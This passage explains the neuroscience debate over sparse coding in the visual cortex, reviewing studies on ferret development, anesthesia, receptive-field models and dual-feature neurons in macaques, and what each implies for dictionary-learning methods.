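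*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) cites six studies that found high sparseness in the primary visual cortex. Five used anesthetized animals, so the sixth, by William Vinje and Jack Gallant (2000), is particularly relevant to normal vision. Other work supporting the hypothesis found that responses become sparser, and neurons less correlated, when a stimulus covers more of the visual field, as we would expect if neurons compete to represent an image.

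But high sparseness alone is hard to interpret, because any neuron that responds selectively will be silent for many stimuli, whether or not the cortex is optimized for sparseness. Berkes and colleagues therefore tested two predictions about changes in sparseness. The first was that a young animal's neural activity should become sparser as it learns about its surroundings. The second was that disrupting the connections between neurons should make activity less sparse, because a network needs these connections to select the sparsest explanation of an image.

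They recorded from 15 ferrets between eye opening and adulthood while the animals watched natural films. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. They also recorded from three rats, awake and at four levels of anesthesia. Earlier work suggested that the anesthetic disrupts connections within the cortex but leaves the visual input mostly intact. Sparseness rose on all three measures as the anesthesia deepened, although it had been predicted to fall.

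The ferret result is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes for Natural Images*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) simulated a network that adjusts its neurons' thresholds to reach a target firing rate. Its activity became less sparse during learning when they started it with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and sparser when they started it with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions reached similar sparseness and developed receptive fields like those in the visual cortex.

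Zylberberg and DeWeese got the same two outcomes from Olshausen and Field's model by changing only the size of the initial atoms. Small atoms need large coefficients, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so many units start out nearly silent and become active only as the atoms grow. They conclude that a mature cortex could use a sparse code even if its activity becomes somewhat less sparse during development. But differences in starting point can't explain the effect of anesthesia, so that result remains a problem for the hypothesis, although it comes from only 39 recorded units and depends on assumptions about what the anesthetic does.

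In *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse coding predicts the right receptive fields. They learned a dictionary of sparse patterns, including corners, curves and crosses, from natural images. They then used 24 of these patterns as the first layer of models that predict how neurons in macaque visual cortex respond. These models predicted the responses better than models built on Gabor functions, especially for neurons that prefer complex shapes. This supports Olshausen and Field's argument from resemblance, but it doesn't show how many neurons are active at once.

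### Sparse neurons and sparse codes

Sparse activity in the neurons matters less for fitting a dictionary to recordings than this debate suggests, because the method only requires the codes to be sparse. In the earlier example, the recording (1.6, 1.2) has two active neurons and a population sparseness of only 0.04, but its code, (0, 0, 2), has a sparseness of 1. Dense neural activity can therefore have a sparse code along other directions.

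If Vinje and Gallant's side of the debate is right, each neuron's activity may be close to a coefficient of a sparse code. Single neurons would then often be good units of analysis, and a dictionary might mostly return atoms with one large entry. If Berkes and colleagues are right, we lose a theoretical reason to expect sparse codes in the visual cortex, but they may still exist. Researchers would have to test for them in each data set, for example by checking whether a sparse fit predicts held-out recordings better than a dense fit with the same number of factors.

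Recent recordings also cast doubt on the idea that a visual neuron stays quiet until its preferred feature appears. In the preprint *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the responses of neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4. They then used these networks to search more than a million natural images for those that would activate each neuron most and least.

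Some neurons were sparse, responding strongly to only a few images. Many others had a higher baseline firing rate, and fired above it for one kind of image and below it for another. The images that suppressed a neuron resembled one another about as much as the images that excited it did, and the two sets didn't seem to be simple opposites. The researchers found the same pattern in mice.

Most of this relies on the models' predictions, but the researchers also checked real responses to images not used in training. For the neurons that were not sparse, the image with the lowest predicted response tended to push activity below the baseline. In V4, similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images explained an average of 23% of the variance in these neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4% for random images, which still leaves most of the variance unexplained.

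A neuron like this could have a rate of 10 + 8a − 6b, where a and b are the strengths of two features. As in Shi and colleagues' example of superposition, the two features can cancel, leaving an ambiguity that only other neurons can resolve. Franke and colleagues found that images that strongly excited or suppressed one neuron also tended to strongly affect others, as we would expect if the features are shared across the population.

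Non-negative factorization would be a poor way to find features in such neurons. Its atoms can't contain the −6, so it would have to represent b as a drop in another component that is active nearly all the time, and the code would no longer be sparse. A dictionary that subtracts the baseline and allows negative entries in its atoms can represent both features with non-negative coefficients, each of which is zero when its feature is absent.
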